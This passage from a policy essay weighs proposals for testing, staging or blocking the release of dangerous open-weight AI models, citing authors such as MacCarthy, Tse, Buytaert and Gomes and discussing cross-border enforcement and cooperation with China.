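With no rules, perhaps 10% of the companies are careless, so *m* is 1,000. About ten serious incidents occur in an average year, and at least one is almost certain. If strict rules reduce the careless share to 0.1%, *m* falls to 10 and the average falls to one incident in ten years. That is an excellent result if the incidents are deleted files or hacked websites, but a 10% chance each year is far too high for an incident that could disable a country's power grid.

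The rules also bind only domestic companies. If another 1,000 careless operators run the same weights in countries without such rules, an incident somewhere remains almost certain, and stricter domestic rules would hardly change that probability. An agent connected to the internet can do damage in any country, regardless of where it runs.

### Proposals to test or block dangerous releases

Because of these limits, several authors have proposed controlling the release of a small number of models. In July 2026 Anthropic supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. Mishcon de Reya agrees with this structure but notes that large companies can afford the tests more easily than small open-source teams, and says AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

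MacCarthy would ban models that fail. He objects that the Trump administration's voluntary review of advanced models apparently excludes open-weight ones, even though publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says that British and American government bodies have recognised restricting a release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that neither government has a clear procedure for doing it.

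Some proposals come from developers of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release if the model crosses a "red line", such as a defined level of biological or hacking ability. They would set the line lower for open weights than for closed models, because publication gives the model to skilled attackers and ordinary users at the same time. They recommend staged release for models that fall below the red line but above a lower warning level. Z.ai voluntarily staged its release of GLM-5.3. It first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and published it in full only after completing its safety evaluations.

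*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and proposes keeping the weights of the most capable systems off the public internet. Independent bodies would assign each system to one of three tiers based on its abilities, autonomy, field of use and safety record. A high score on any one of these would put it in a stricter tier. Students and hobbyists could still download weaker models.

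Buytaert favours open weights and would block a release only in exceptional cases. A government should first have clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

- Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
- Would blocking it meaningfully reduce that danger, and not merely move access to another country or website?

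He uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary product failures. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he expected one eventually would.

The test sensibly protects against banning models merely because they are Chinese or compete with American products. But clear evidence may arrive too late, since nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The test could also prevent action against unlikely but very large harms. A 1% chance that a release leads to a pandemic costing €5 trillion is worth €50 billion to avoid, but hardly anyone would call that clear evidence.

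The condition that a block must reduce the danger is also very hard for one government to meet alone. If the US government blocked an American model, a Chinese developer might soon publish a similar one, and the Chinese government could make the same argument about American developers. Each government might then correctly conclude that acting alone is pointless, even if blocking both models would make both countries safer. The test therefore makes more sense if governments also consider what a joint block would achieve.

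Gomes argues more broadly that a restriction in one country can do harm. He expects people without a good legal alternative to turn to informal copies and foreign providers, where nobody supervises them. As evidence that prohibitions lead people to hide their use, he cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, in which 69% suspected or knew that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Both examples show that people evade bans, but not how many others obey them. Gomes thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more users within the law, though not those determined to avoid oversight.

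MacCarthy answers that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals ignore the law. A US ban could reach the sites where most people get weights, such as Hugging Face, and the companies whose servers they use to run large models, such as Amazon. Driving a dangerous model underground would make it less attractive to ordinary users. This is a good answer for companies and casual users, but it is less convincing for a biological attacker, who might need only one copy and has a strong reason to look for it.

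MacCarthy relies on cooperation with China to deal with providers and users abroad. He thinks an agreement is feasible if limited to narrow technical dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, since neither government wants these. He would make passing safety tests a condition for selling any AI model in the United States, which would give Beijing a reason to negotiate. Like California's SB 53, this condition would have the least effect on a developer that only gives its weights away.

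Mishcon de Reya doubts that even a successful restriction would last, because other developers catch up and thieves steal weights. It thinks keeping weights closed may delay the long-term outcome but does not change it. A delay still has some value while other defences are unfinished. If governments delayed the release of a dangerous model by a year from December 2026, the American rules on DNA orders would be in full force before anyone could download it.
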